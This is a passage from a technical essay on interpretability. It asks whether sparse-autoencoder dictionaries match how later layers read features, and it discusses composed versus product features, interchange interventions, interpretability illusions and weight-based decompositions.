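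All 1,050 features in the example are single numbers, and all can be read linearly, with a typical error of about 0.14 for the animals. Only the claim about the sum fails. That claim does not follow from linear reading, though Bushnaq thought that many people assume it does.

Conversely, Garg and colleagues found that an activation can be a sum of features that are hard to read. The number of dimensions needed to recover k active features out of m grows only as k log(m/k) if any decoding method is allowed, but nearly as k² if the features are read with dot products. In some cases, no method can recover the features. Shi and colleagues give the example of three evenly spaced directions in a plane, which add up to zero. When all three features are active at full strength, the activation is the same as when none are.

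We could make the 1,050 features add up to h. Storage directions can differ from reading directions, so we could leave every value alone and make the storage directions half as long. But a circuit that reads along "elephant" would still get half of its input from the attributes, so the graph would be no simpler. The example is still a counterexample to the stronger claim that the activation is a sum of features along the directions in which circuits read them.

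Coloured shapes are a less clean counterexample than animals. To read "red square" exactly, a dot product must give 1 for red squares and 0 for the other three objects, which the parallelogram test rules out in an additive layer. A neuron with a suitable bias can still detect red squares, but this is a weaker kind of reading. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and equally long, the "red square" and "red circle" directions overlap by 0.5, compared with about 0.14 for two of Bushnaq's animals.

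### Is an elephant a feature at all?

A commenter objected that Bushnaq's animals were only combinations of attributes. The layer has no direction for "elephant" independent of its attributes, so it could not represent a tiny elephant or distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with identical attributes. The commenter compared the animals to the merged latents that Till had warned about. A good dictionary should contain the attributes, which can vary freely, not arbitrary combinations of them.

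Bushnaq replied that the layer can represent a tiny elephant. Suppose elephants have a size of 0.14, and we add one unit of "tiny", which points the opposite way to "size". The size reading becomes −0.86, and the elephant reading falls from 1 to 0.86. Circuits for elephants and circuits for tiny things can still respond, and another circuit could store facts about tiny elephants by reading the sum of the two directions. As a side effect, a rabbit described as cute gets a higher cuteness reading than "cute" alone, which Bushnaq didn't find strange.

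The layer can't give an elephant arbitrary values for all 50 attributes at once. Bushnaq conceded this but pointed out that randomly placed features have a similar limit. In 50 dimensions, only about seven (√50) of these features can be active together before interference becomes too large.

The commenter also suggested that such a model might arise if pink elephants never came up in training. A circuit that should detect elephants might then detect "elephant plus grey" instead, because nothing in the data would have corrected it.

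Another commenter thought fine-tuning would reveal the difference between a real elephant feature and a list of attributes. If the model were trained further to learn which animals' names score highly in Scrabble, an existing circuit for "afraid of mice" would still read grey, big and mammal, while newer circuits might also read a high Scrabble score. A tool that labelled both combinations "elephant" would misdescribe the model. If elephants had their own direction, the old and new circuits would at least share that.

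Bushnaq agreed that a tool should not merge the two, but thought this could happen in any model. Fine-tuning might move an ordinary elephant direction slightly to reduce interference, while older circuits kept reading the original direction. Such differences would be easy to miss, since the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99 if the Scrabble score adds one attribute of typical strength.

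To show that the argument didn't depend on elephants being pure sums of attributes, Bushnaq proposed a version with 100 dimensions. Fifty hold the attributes, and the other fifty hold a random identity direction for each animal. A dictionary of attributes and identities can rebuild the activation without counting anything twice, and it suits any circuit that reads only the identities. But a circuit can distinguish animals better by reading the whole direction, attributes included. If the two halves are equally strong, the typical interference from another animal is 10% of the signal, compared with 14% when the circuit reads only the identity. A circuit that reads the whole direction would have 51 connections in this dictionary, so Bushnaq seems right that the problem remains.

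The weights determine whether any circuit reads along the elephant direction, but not what should be called basic, which is also part of this dispute. If a circuit does read along that direction, an attribute dictionary makes that circuit hard to recognise, even if elephants are nothing more than their attributes.

### Compositional within a task, sparse across tasks

In another of Bushnaq's thought experiments, a network draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness and tail length, and the next thirty layers draw from those numbers. An SAE trained on the later layers would probably learn features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a wider one might learn "fat giraffe". But the drawing circuits read only the fifty numbers, and no circuit reads the animal features. If we set the numbers to suit a unicorn, the network would draw one,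 even if its training data contained no unicorns.

Bushnaq thought this was typical. Variables useful for computation can usually occur in any combination, as temperature and volume can in physics, but SAEs are designed to find variables that are rarely active.

A commenter replied that a language model is different because it has a huge number of tasks and works on roughly one at a time. A code with separate coordinates for every variable of every task would use most of its capacity to represent absurd combinations, such as an animal's height, the mood of a Latin verb and a position in a computer program. A model can save space by reusing the same dimensions for different tasks. Its variables would then be compositional within each task and sparse across tasks. The commenter thought SAEs could handle this, because a dictionary of limited size has too few latents to use 1,000 on animals when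 50 would be enough.

That is a good reason to expect sparsity in language models, but the protection it offers depends on the size of the dictionary. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks like drawing animals, with a total of 50,000 attribute latents and a million composed latents. The largest SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained has 131,072 latents, enough for the attributes but not the composed latents. The largest that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million, enough for both. A top-k SAE that allows 32 active latents could not use all 50 of a task's attributes at once, however many latents it had in total.

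The reply also doesn't resolve the conflict between animals and attributes, since both kinds of circuit can operate on the same text. Different tasks may also share directions. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that represents numbers on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 and adds them on each circle separately. For 6 + 8, the circles with periods 5 and 10 both give 4. The model seems to reuse this machinery to work out months, and Goodfire's experiments with steering along the circles support this. This is evidence that topics share directions, as in Bushnaq's example of size, but not that different circuits need incompatible dictionaries.

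### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, criticised a broader assumption, the strong feature hypothesis. Smith distinguished two forms of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak form, networks represent many of their variables as directions, and Smith thought the evidence for this was good. In the strong form, the whole computation works on such directions. The strong feature hypothesis adds that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. If it were true, a long enough list of directions would completely describe a model, and researchers could check the model's safety by going through the list.

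Smith doubted that the world divides into simple concepts in the way this requires. It isn't clear whether "dog" or "greyhound" is simpler, or whether a network should have a feature for each. Adding more features to the list may not help. Smith compared a dictionary that lists nine coloured shapes, instead of three colours and three shapes, to a man in a Borges story. The man has a perfect memory and gives every number its own name, but can't see that this defeats the purpose of a number system.

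A direction may also have a clear role without a clear meaning. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't describe anything in the program's input or output.

Smith's most radical objection, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, was that a system can act on knowledge without storing it as a separate item. A chess program may prefer one move to another because a search through many possible continuations rated it higher. We could find a variable that stores the chosen move, but there may be none that stores the reason for choosing it. Smith suggested that circuits might therefore be more fundamental than features, which would be an occasional by-product of what circuits do.

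Smith observed that in small language models, some latents signaled whether a noun was singular or plural in circuits that handle relative clauses. Across the whole dataset, many of the same latents were most active on something more specific, so a description of their role in one circuit would have been misleading as a general label.

Bushnaq's argument is narrower than Smith's. Bushnaq grants that the model computes with elementary features and that each is a number along a direction. The 1,050 directions could even be a complete list of the variables in that part of the model, but the list still wouldn't be a dictionary for the activations. Smith later thought the criticism should have been stated more confidently, but still regarded SAEs as useful for exploration.

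### The case for one dictionary

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, made the strongest recent case on the other side. They proved that, under certain conditions, a layer has only one efficient dictionary. If a dictionary of M latents rebuilds every activation exactly with at most K active at a time, any different dictionary that also rebuilds them exactly needs at least K active latents on some inputs, and at least 2K if it has fewer than M latents in total. The proof requires the directions to be distinct enough to recover the latents' values, and every set of K latents to occur together in sufficiently varied proportions in the data.

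For coloured shapes of equal strength, this theorem selects the composed dictionary. With 12 colours and 30 shapes, all at right angles, the composed dictionary has M = 360 and K = 1, so richness requires only that each combination occurs. The product dictionary has 42 latents but uses two at a time, which equals 2K. The theorem selects the same dictionary whether the later neurons are separate or conjunctive readers. In Bushnaq's example, if each text mentions one animal, the theorem selects the animals, but this doesn't change the circuits that read size. A layer can therefore have a unique efficient dictionary that many of its circuits don't use.

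The theorem doesn't always favour combinations. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person needs to describe a tree on its own. Separate words are more efficient here because trees and sidewalks sometimes occur apart, whereas a colour in our pictures always comes with a shape.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with a median of 1% for principal component analysis. Some broad latents, such as one for words beginning with "a", split up as the SAEs grew and then returned in the largest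 ones.

These results count against the view that learned dictionaries are arbitrary. They don't show whether later circuits use the recovered directions, because the vectors in the experiment were the models' final outputs. The researchers suggest testing the running sum inside a language model next.

### Several readers of one curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text, a case where several components read the same few dimensions. The model has to track how many characters the current line already contains.

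The researchers found two good descriptions of this count. One uses ten latents, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. The other is a twisting curve with a point for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions contain 95% of the variation along it. When the researchers replaced the count's position in those six dimensions with that of a different count, the model changed its prediction about the line break.

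A weighted sum of the activations also predicted the count, with an R² of 0.985. But the model doesn't store the count along a single line, so the count is a real example of a number that can be read linearly without being one of the terms that add up to the activations.

Attention heads compare this curve with a similar one for the line's width. Each head rotates one curve to line up with the other at a particular offset, so it responds most strongly when a certain number of characters remain on the line. Together, several heads with different offsets give a precise estimate of that number. Gurnee and colleagues found this easier to understand with the curves than with the latents, which break the computation into many small interactions. But the latents had helped them find the mechanism, and the curves were practical only because they knew which quantity to look for.

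The heads show that the most useful description can depend on the operation a researcher wants to explain, even within one small part of a layer. They all compare counts, though, so they aren't an example of one circuit reading a combination and another reading its parts.

Whether the features are composed or product may therefore depend on the circuit, with no single answer for the layer. Suppose our two-dimensional layer feeds one neuron that reads colour and another that detects the conjunction of red and square. "Red" is the right variable for the first neuron and "red square" for the second. If we choose a single dictionary for both, we learn nothing about the layer, because we are only choosing which neuron to describe more simply.

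Bushnaq guessed that such disagreements are common in language models, because their many circuits have no obvious reason to share a set of directions. To avoid choosing a dictionary first, Bushnaq proposed splitting the weights into simple circuits and then inferring the features from the directions those circuits read and write. In the animal example, this should recover both the animals and the attributes.

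## Experiments that test how later layers read a feature

If circuits can read the same layer in different ways, researchers have to test the readers one at a time. The simplest test is to show the model all four coloured shapes, record one reader's output on each, and apply the parallelogram calculation to the outputs instead of the activations:

interaction = output(red square) − output(red circle) − output(blue square) + output(blue circle)

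The interaction is the effect of shape on a neuron's output for red objects minus the effect for blue ones. It is 0 for a "red" neuron, which outputs 1, 1, 0 and 0, and 1 for a "red square" neuron, which outputs 1, 0, 0 and 0.

A separate reader must have an interaction of 0 and also ignore one factor altogether, so we need to measure the average effects of colour and shape as well. For example, a neuron that adds 1 for red and 1 for square outputs 2, 1, 1 and 0, so its interaction is 0 even though it depends on both factors. The choice of pictures matters too, because a neuron that responds only to purple stars outputs 0 on all four of ours and seems to have no interaction.

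With more colours and shapes, we can split the outputs into a mean, a part for each factor and an interaction part, as Trager and colleagues did with activations. For the "red square" neuron, the interaction part accounts for a third of the variance across our four objects, but 82% across a grid of 10 colours and 10 shapes. Because the percentage depends on the set of inputs, it is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were used.

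### Where to measure

The calculation has to use the neuron's output after its ReLU, because in an additive layer any weighted sum the neuron computes before the ReLU has an interaction of 0. For the conjunctive reader ReLU(0.5x + y − 1), the sums for the four objects are 1, −1, −1 and −3, so their interaction is 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0. After the ReLU, the outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the interaction is 1.

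In the layer with a third dimension z, the interaction before the ReLU is 4 times the neuron's weight on z. Measuring the interaction before and after the ReLU therefore shows whether it was already present in the layer or the neuron created it.

Measuring an interaction at the model's final output is easier, but the result is harder to interpret. Suppose one neuron detects red, another detects squares, and a third neuron in a later layer computes ReLU(red + square − 1). The output has an interaction of 1 even though each neuron that reads the original layer detects only one of the two features. Interactions can also cancel. If a "red square" neuron and a "red circle" neuron feed into the same sum, the sum is 1 for red squares and red circles and 0 for squares and circles of other colours, as if a single neuron had read colour.

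The scale matters as well. Language models output probabilities, and researchers often use their logarithms. Suppose the model gives some word these probabilities after each of the four pictures:

| | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle | Interaction in probabilities | Interaction in log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
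| Second model | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.76 |

In the first model, a square always doubles the probability, and in the second it always adds 0.2. Neither scale is the correct one, so a small interaction at the output is weak evidence about how later layers read the feature. The pattern 1, 0, 0, 0 is more reliable because, with three equal values, it has an interaction on any scale that preserves the order of the outputs.

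### Swapping one factor between inputs

Researchers use interchange interventions, also called activation patching, to find which part of a layer carries the colour, which the four-picture test does not show. They run the model on a base input, replace part of an activation with its value from a source input, and check whether the output changes as predicted. If the base is a blue square, the source is a red circle, and the replaced part carries only the colour, the model should respond as it would to a red square.

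*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the variable to swap lies along a direction instead of in a single neuron. A tiny network computes "p and q" by rotating its two inputs by 20 degrees, adding the resulting neuron values and subtracting 1.8. A positive result means "true". Replacing the first input of the base (0, 1) with that of the source (1, 1) should change the answer to "true". Copying the first neuron's value from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false", because each neuron mixes the two inputs. Undoing the rotation, swapping the first coordinate and rotating again gives 0.08, which is "true".

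In this network, p and q are perfectly separate variables, yet the output is a conjunction of the two. A successful swap therefore doesn't show that the reader is separate. Our examples follow the same pattern:

| Geometry | Reader | Swapping only the colour coordinate | Interaction in the reader's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Separate | Always works | 0 |
| Additive | Conjunctive | Always works | 1 |
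| With an interaction direction | Separate | Always works | 0 |
| With an interaction direction | Conjunctive | Fails for some pairs | 1 |

In the additive layer, the swap makes a blue square's activation identical to a red square's, so every later component responds correctly. When the layer has an interaction direction, the swap leaves z at the wrong value and the conjunctive reader stays off, as in the earlier editing example. The swap test and the four-picture test aren't interchangeable, because the first detects whether a circuit needs the interaction direction and the second detects whether it combines the factors.

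A perfect swap score doesn't rule out the composed description either. We could treat "object" as one variable with four values and swap the whole activation, which always works, so both descriptions can pass. The product description passes a harder test because colour and shape must each be swappable without the other. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once (2025)* describes the general strategy of proposing an algorithm and then searching the activations for its variables.

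### Learning which directions to swap

In a real model, nobody knows the right directions in advance, so Geiger and colleagues proposed distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn them. Training adjusts a rotation of the activations and leaves the model's weights fixed, so that swapping the first few rotated coordinates produces the output the researcher's algorithm predicts. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

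They also tested whether a subspace that seems to hold a combination can be split into its parts, which is close to our red-square question. The first network received four objects, w, x, y and z, and had to decide whether "w equals x" has the same truth value as "y equals z". DAS found subspaces for the two equalities with 100% accuracy, while groups of ordinary neurons reached at most 73%. They then searched the subspace for "w equals x" for a smaller one that held only w. Accuracy was 51%, which is chance, so the network had stored the relation without its parts.

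The second network was BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS again reached 100% for a variable that represents whether the first word implies the second. This time the subspace could be split into one part for each word, with an accuracy of up to 98%. The subspace that seemed to hold a single variable for the relation held the identities of the two words, from which later layers could still compute the relation.

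These experiments show why a label such as "entailment" or "red square" is not enough to tell us how later layers read a feature. Both subspaces passed the first test perfectly, and only the second distinguished them. The accuracies were measured on the same examples used to train the rotations, so they may be somewhat high, but the gap between 51% and 98% is hard to explain that way.

### Changing a city's country but not its language

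*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test built from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. While the model processes a prompt about Paris, the researcher replaces one feature's value with its value from a prompt about Tokyo. If the feature represents the continent, the model should then place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French.

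The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute, and the Iso score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged. The final score is their average. On Llama2-7B, with cities and other entities not used to train the methods, replacing the whole activation scored 40.5%, an SAE 48.6% and DAS 56.5%. A version of DAS also trained to keep the other attributes fixed scored 60.1%.

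The five supervised methods could separate language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. Because they all failed on the same pairs, the difficulty probably lies in the model. The cause could be an interaction direction, or the model could be inferring the language from the country. If it is inferring the language, changing the country should change the language too, and a perfect Iso score, which requires the language to stay the same, would be a mistake.

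*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes a version of RAVEL that learns which latent values to transfer from Tokyo to Paris. It is one of the few standard tests that score product and composed dictionaries differently. If an SAE has a single "Paris" latent that holds every attribute, swapping it for "Tokyo" changes them all. The SAE then scores 100% on Cause, because the target attribute changes, and 0% on Iso, because the other attributes change too, for an average of 50%. A dictionary with a separate latent for each attribute could average 100%. But each RAVEL prompt tests one attribute, so the test mostly involves circuits that need only one. A circuit that responds to a particular combination of country and language would not affect the score.

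### How far effects add up

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (October 2026), Ma, Mei and Sala applied the difference of differences to SAE latents in language models. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents and removed different subsets of them, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, including the SAE's reconstruction error. They measured the effect on a single number at the model's output, usually how much higher the model scored the right answer than a wrong one.

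Write g(S) for that number when the model keeps the latents in the set S. If the effects add up, g(S) is a constant plus a fixed amount for each latent in S. The additivity residual measures how badly the best such sum fails:

additivity residual = variance in g that the best sum leaves unexplained / total variance in g

For two latents i and j, with a set S of other latents kept in both cases, the interaction is

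g(S with i and j) − g(S with i) − g(S with j) + g(S)

This is the four-picture calculation with "present" and "absent" in place of red and blue. If every later step were a weighted sum plus a constant, all such interactions and the residual would be 0. Ma and colleagues tested readouts of that kind and measured residuals below 10⁻¹².

In our additive layer, the conjunctive reader ReLU(0.5x + y − 1) outputs 1 when both "red" and "square" are present and 0 otherwise. The best additive fit to this output predicts 0.75 when both are present, 0.25 when only one is, and −0.25 when neither is. This leaves a third of the variance unexplained, giving a residual of 0.33. The residual for the separate reader ReLU(0.5x) is 0.

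There are 65,536 subsets of 16 latents. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 for each prompt, fitted the sum on 256 and tested it on the other 128. The median residual was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour they covered. At the main layers of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, the medians ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so a simple sum explained 92% to 98% of the variation.

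Small residuals can have explanations other than separate readers. A neuron that adds colour and shape depends on both but has a residual of 0. Small changes to an activation also tend to have nearly additive effects, even when large ones don't. When the researchers removed only half of each latent's contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings. Residuals were also larger at earlier layers, which are followed by more computation, and reached 0.32 in Llama.

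To test whether SAE latents are special, the researchers then compared them with random rotations that mix the 16 contributions into 16 new ones with the same total, in the same part of activation space. The SAE latents had the lower median residual in all 18 comparisons. The gap was large for subject-verb agreement in Mistral (0.022 against 0.120) and tiny for comparing numbers in the same model (0.0646 against 0.0656). This is good evidence that SAE latents fit later computation better than arbitrary directions do.

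However, the experiment compares SAEs with random rotations, not composed dictionaries with product ones. For "red" and "square" alone, the rotations that the method allows can only keep the two contributions as they are or swap them. The residual would also unfairly favor a composed dictionary, as L0 does. A composed dictionary describes a red square with one latent, which has no other latent to interact with, so the residual is 0 whichever reader follows.

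Adding a term for each pair of latents improved the predictions in all 18 settings, raising the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs from 0.978 to 0.996. The same number of randomly chosen three-way terms helped less, so the gain did not come just from having more terms.

Pairs mattered more when the researchers added latents to steer the model. They took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B and measured accuracy on 1,400 exam questions for 1,024 combinations. Summing the directions' separate effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Adding pair terms reduced this to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78. The directions act at 16 different layers, so some of the interactions probably arise between layers. Even so, testing steering directions one at a time would predict their joint effect poorly.

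### "Mine" and "yours" in Othello

Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of earlier moves, is the clearest case of a model with different variables from the ones researchers expected. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained probes to recover the board from the model's activations, classifying each square as black, white or empty. The successful probes were nonlinear, so it was unclear whether the model or the probe had computed the board state.

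*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes can classify board squares when the categories are "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player to move. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), such probes were 90.8% accurate at the first layer and 99.5% accurate from the sixth. Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction for a square changed which moves the model treated as legal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these linear edits worked only with the "mine" and "yours" coding.

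Suppose we apply the four-picture test to a "mine" neuron, using the colour of the disc and the player to move as factors. The neuron outputs 1 when the disc's colour matches the player to move and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 and the neuron looks strongly conjunctive. If we use "mine or yours" as a factor instead, the same neuron is a separate reader. The test measures how a neuron responds to the factors we choose, but it can't show that we chose the wrong ones.

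Representing discs as "mine" and "yours" suits what the model has to compute. A legal move traps the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, so the rule is the same for both players in these terms. If the board were represented in black and white, every component that reads it would also have to account for whose turn it is. "Black" is the XOR of "mine" and "white to move", so a linear probe could read it only if the layer had an interaction direction.

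Later work has mostly supported the result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance, so the activations held no second copy of the board state that a linear probe could read.

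But the model's representation of the board is less complete than the first results suggested. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) cites evidence that this representation is fragile, especially for different boards that allow the same next moves. Its own analysis suggests that this is because the most direct training signal favours features that help to predict the next move. This fits the idea that what a layer stores depends partly on what later layers use.

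### Words and digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found both separate variables and combinations in one production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one experiment, the model completed a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. The researchers swapped the features for either the operation ("opposite" to "synonym"), the operand ("small" to "hot") or the language, and left the other features alone. Each swap changed the answer as expected. For example, replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the word for "cold" in each language.

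This is strong evidence that the three factors can be swapped separately, which a dictionary with one latent for "the opposite of small in French" would hide. But some later component has to combine the factors, because the model's answer is one particular word that depends on all three. The evidence therefore doesn't show that every later component reads them separately.

The same model used features for combinations to add numbers. For 36 + 59, one feature responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promoted answers ending in 5. A parallel pathway estimated the rough size of the sum. The digit feature is on for 6 and 9 but off for 6 and 8, 5 and 9, or 5 and 8, so it has an interaction of 1, like a "red square" neuron.

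The features in this study are latents from a sparse dictionary that approximates parts of the model, so the sparsity penalty may have made the digit-pair features more likely. The number circles that Goodfire found in another model do not require a separate feature for every pair. A model cannot get the last digit of a sum by adding separate scores for the two digits, so it has to combine them somewhere, but it is still unclear whether it uses one unit for each pair.

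### When an intervention creates the effect

All tests that edit activations can produce misleading results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how a swap can seem to find a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents red as (1, 0) and blue as (−1, 0), and the model's output is the second number. The output is 0 for both colours, so colour has no effect on it.

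Suppose we now swap along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The red and blue activations differ by √2 along this direction, so the swap adds (1, 1) to the blue activation and gives (0, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1 because the diagonal combines a direction that distinguishes the colours but does not affect the output with a "dormant" direction that affects the output but has the same value for both colours. The swap therefore makes the diagonal look as if it carries colour to the output, although it does not.

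Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in language models too. One task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. In a layer that contributed almost nothing to the task, DAS found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names. They also found a direction for the same information in the transformer's running sum, and confirmed it with further tests of the mechanism. They concluded that swaps in the running sum are less prone to the illusion.

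In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the definition is too broad, because good explanations can count as illusions under it. They attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Part of this objection follows from the difference between storage and reading directions. If a layer stores "red" along (1, 1) and a neuron reads along (0, 1), the first component of the stored vector has no effect on the neuron, but "red" still reaches it through the second.

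Swapping the whole activation separates these two cases. In the illusion, the swap gives (1, 0) and the output stays at 0. With a real "red" feature, the output changes. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turned this into a general check by proving that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of swapping the whole. In our example, one diagonal changes the output by 1 and the other by −1, for a total of 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if swapping the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

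This happens often. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation. The usual training objective rewards larger effects even beyond what the model itself would produce. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the objective to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. A very large effect from a learned "red" direction is therefore a reason to check the effect of swapping the whole activation.

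A similar problem can make a combination look important when the model does not use it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained an intervention on an absurd grammar rule, in which sentences about men take a singular verb and sentences about women take a plural one. The language model Pythia-1B does not follow this rule, but it has one direction that distinguishes the subject's gender and another that affects the verb. A slightly more flexible version of DAS learned to connect the two, so that swapping the gender changed the verb.

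We could make the same mistake with our layer that has an interaction direction and only separate readers. A red square has z = 1 and a red circle has z = −1. If the method can stretch directions as well as rotate them, it can turn this difference of −2 in z into a change of −4 in x. The colour reader ReLU(0.5x) then falls from 1 to 0. An incidental XOR direction therefore seems to control the neuron, even though the neuron has zero weight on that direction.

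Sutter and colleagues found a more plausible-looking case in Llama-3.1 8B. In two-digit addition, a model might store whether to carry a one. Their method found a plane in which swaps changed the tens digit correctly. But removing the plane reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, which suggests that the model barely relied on it, although models can sometimes compensate for a removed part. They also found that, within the plane, the direction separating the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For subject-verb number agreement, the two directions lined up.

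Edited activations can also be unlike anything the model produces naturally. Removing "red" from a red square gives (0, 1), an object with a shape but no colour. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless changes of this kind, which have no effect on later layers, from those that activate pathways the model doesn't normally use. A failed swap may therefore be evidence of an interaction direction, or the unnatural activation may have disturbed something unrelated. The four-picture test avoids this problem because it uses only real inputs, so it is the better test to start with when researchers can find or make all four.

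### Maps that can fit anything

DAS normally learns a rotation, which assumes that variables correspond to directions. A more flexible method could also find variables stored in curved or more complicated patterns, but allowing any one-to-one map between activations and variables makes the test meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, almost any algorithm then fits any network that gives the right answers.

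The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from its activation, compute what the proposed algorithm would output, and select an activation that produces that output. For our four objects, such a map could make colour, shape, their XOR or "red square" appear to be the variable the model uses.

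On the task with two names, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With rotations, accuracy instead rose during training roughly as the model learned, which is a reason to prefer them, although *Parasite Features* later showed that even a little extra flexibility can cause trouble. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a nonlinearly stored variable with a causal role in a pretrained large language model, so researchers may not lose much by restricting the map.

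The best safeguard in these experiments was to test on examples left out of training. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested the nonlinear map on names it hadn't been trained on, it failed. We could run the same test on coloured shapes by training the swap without purple stars, then using it to move "purple" from a circle to a star. If the model stores colour separately and the method has found where, the swap should still work.

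## Decompositions built from downstream computation and weights

Someone has to propose variables, such as colour and shape, before an intervention test can be run. A decomposition method might find the variables itself if its training included information about what later layers do. Some methods use this information to train a dictionary of activations, while others decompose the model's weights.

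### Dictionaries with downstream information

An end-to-end SAE reconstructs one layer's activations, but its loss compares the model's final outputs with and without the reconstruction, so the SAE can leave out whatever later layers don't use. Suppose the only neuron that reads our two-dimensional layer is ReLU(0.5x), which responds to red. A single latent for "red" is then enough to reproduce the model's output on all four objects. If the only neuron is instead the conjunctive reader ReLU(0.5x + y − 1), a single latent for "red square" is enough. The end-to-end SAE can find the right variable in each model, even though the activations are the same in both.

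The sparsity penalty fails to select the right features when one neuron reads colour and another reads shape. Let the neurons be ReLU(0.5x) for colour and ReLU(y) for shape. Latents for "red" and "square" reproduce both outputs. Two are active on a red square, one on a red circle, one on a blue square and none on a blue circle, so the average L0 is 1. Latents for "red square", "red circle" and "blue square" also reproduce both outputs, with an average L0 of 0.75. The penalty therefore favours the combinations, even though each neuron reads only colour or only shape.

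A transcoder learns from a layer's input and output together. It reads the input and predicts the output with a sparse set of latents that stand in for the layer's neurons. If the layer consists of the same two neurons, the transcoder could simply copy them. But it gets a lower L0 by using three latents instead:

ReLU(0.5x + y − 1), ReLU(0.5x − y − 1) and ReLU(−0.5x + y − 1)

These respond to red squares, red circles and blue squares respectively, and together can reproduce the layer's output exactly. The transcoder would then describe two separate readers as three conjunctive ones that the model doesn't have.

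Crosscoders use a single set of latents to rebuild the activations of several layers. This doesn't help if colour and shape are additive in all of those layers, because one "red square" latent can still replace a colour latent and a shape latent in every layer. A commenter raised this objection with Bushnaq and Chughtai, who had listed transcoders and crosscoders as possible remedies. The commenter also described a layer that only rotates a complicated curve. A crosscoder would split the curve into segments before and after the rotation, even though the layer doesn't use the segments. Bushnaq and Chughtai agreed that plain transcoders and crosscoders have much the same problems as ordinary SAEs, but thought they were a step in the right direction.

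Other methods use gradients, which measure how much an output would change if the activation changed slightly. Gradient SAEs use them to help choose which latents to keep on an input. Jacobian SAEs train one SAE on a layer's input and another on its output, and penalise connections between the active latents of the two. This penalty resembles the simplest-graph criterion, but it counts connections one input at a time and so shares L0's bias. If a layer passes colour and shape on unchanged, a red square uses two connections with the product latents and one with the composed latents.

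### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead, since these determine how every neuron reads its input. It writes them as a sum of parameter components, in the hope that each component carries out one step of the model's computation. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the approach, and later versions made its requirements stricter. There are now four:

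1. The components add up to the original weights.
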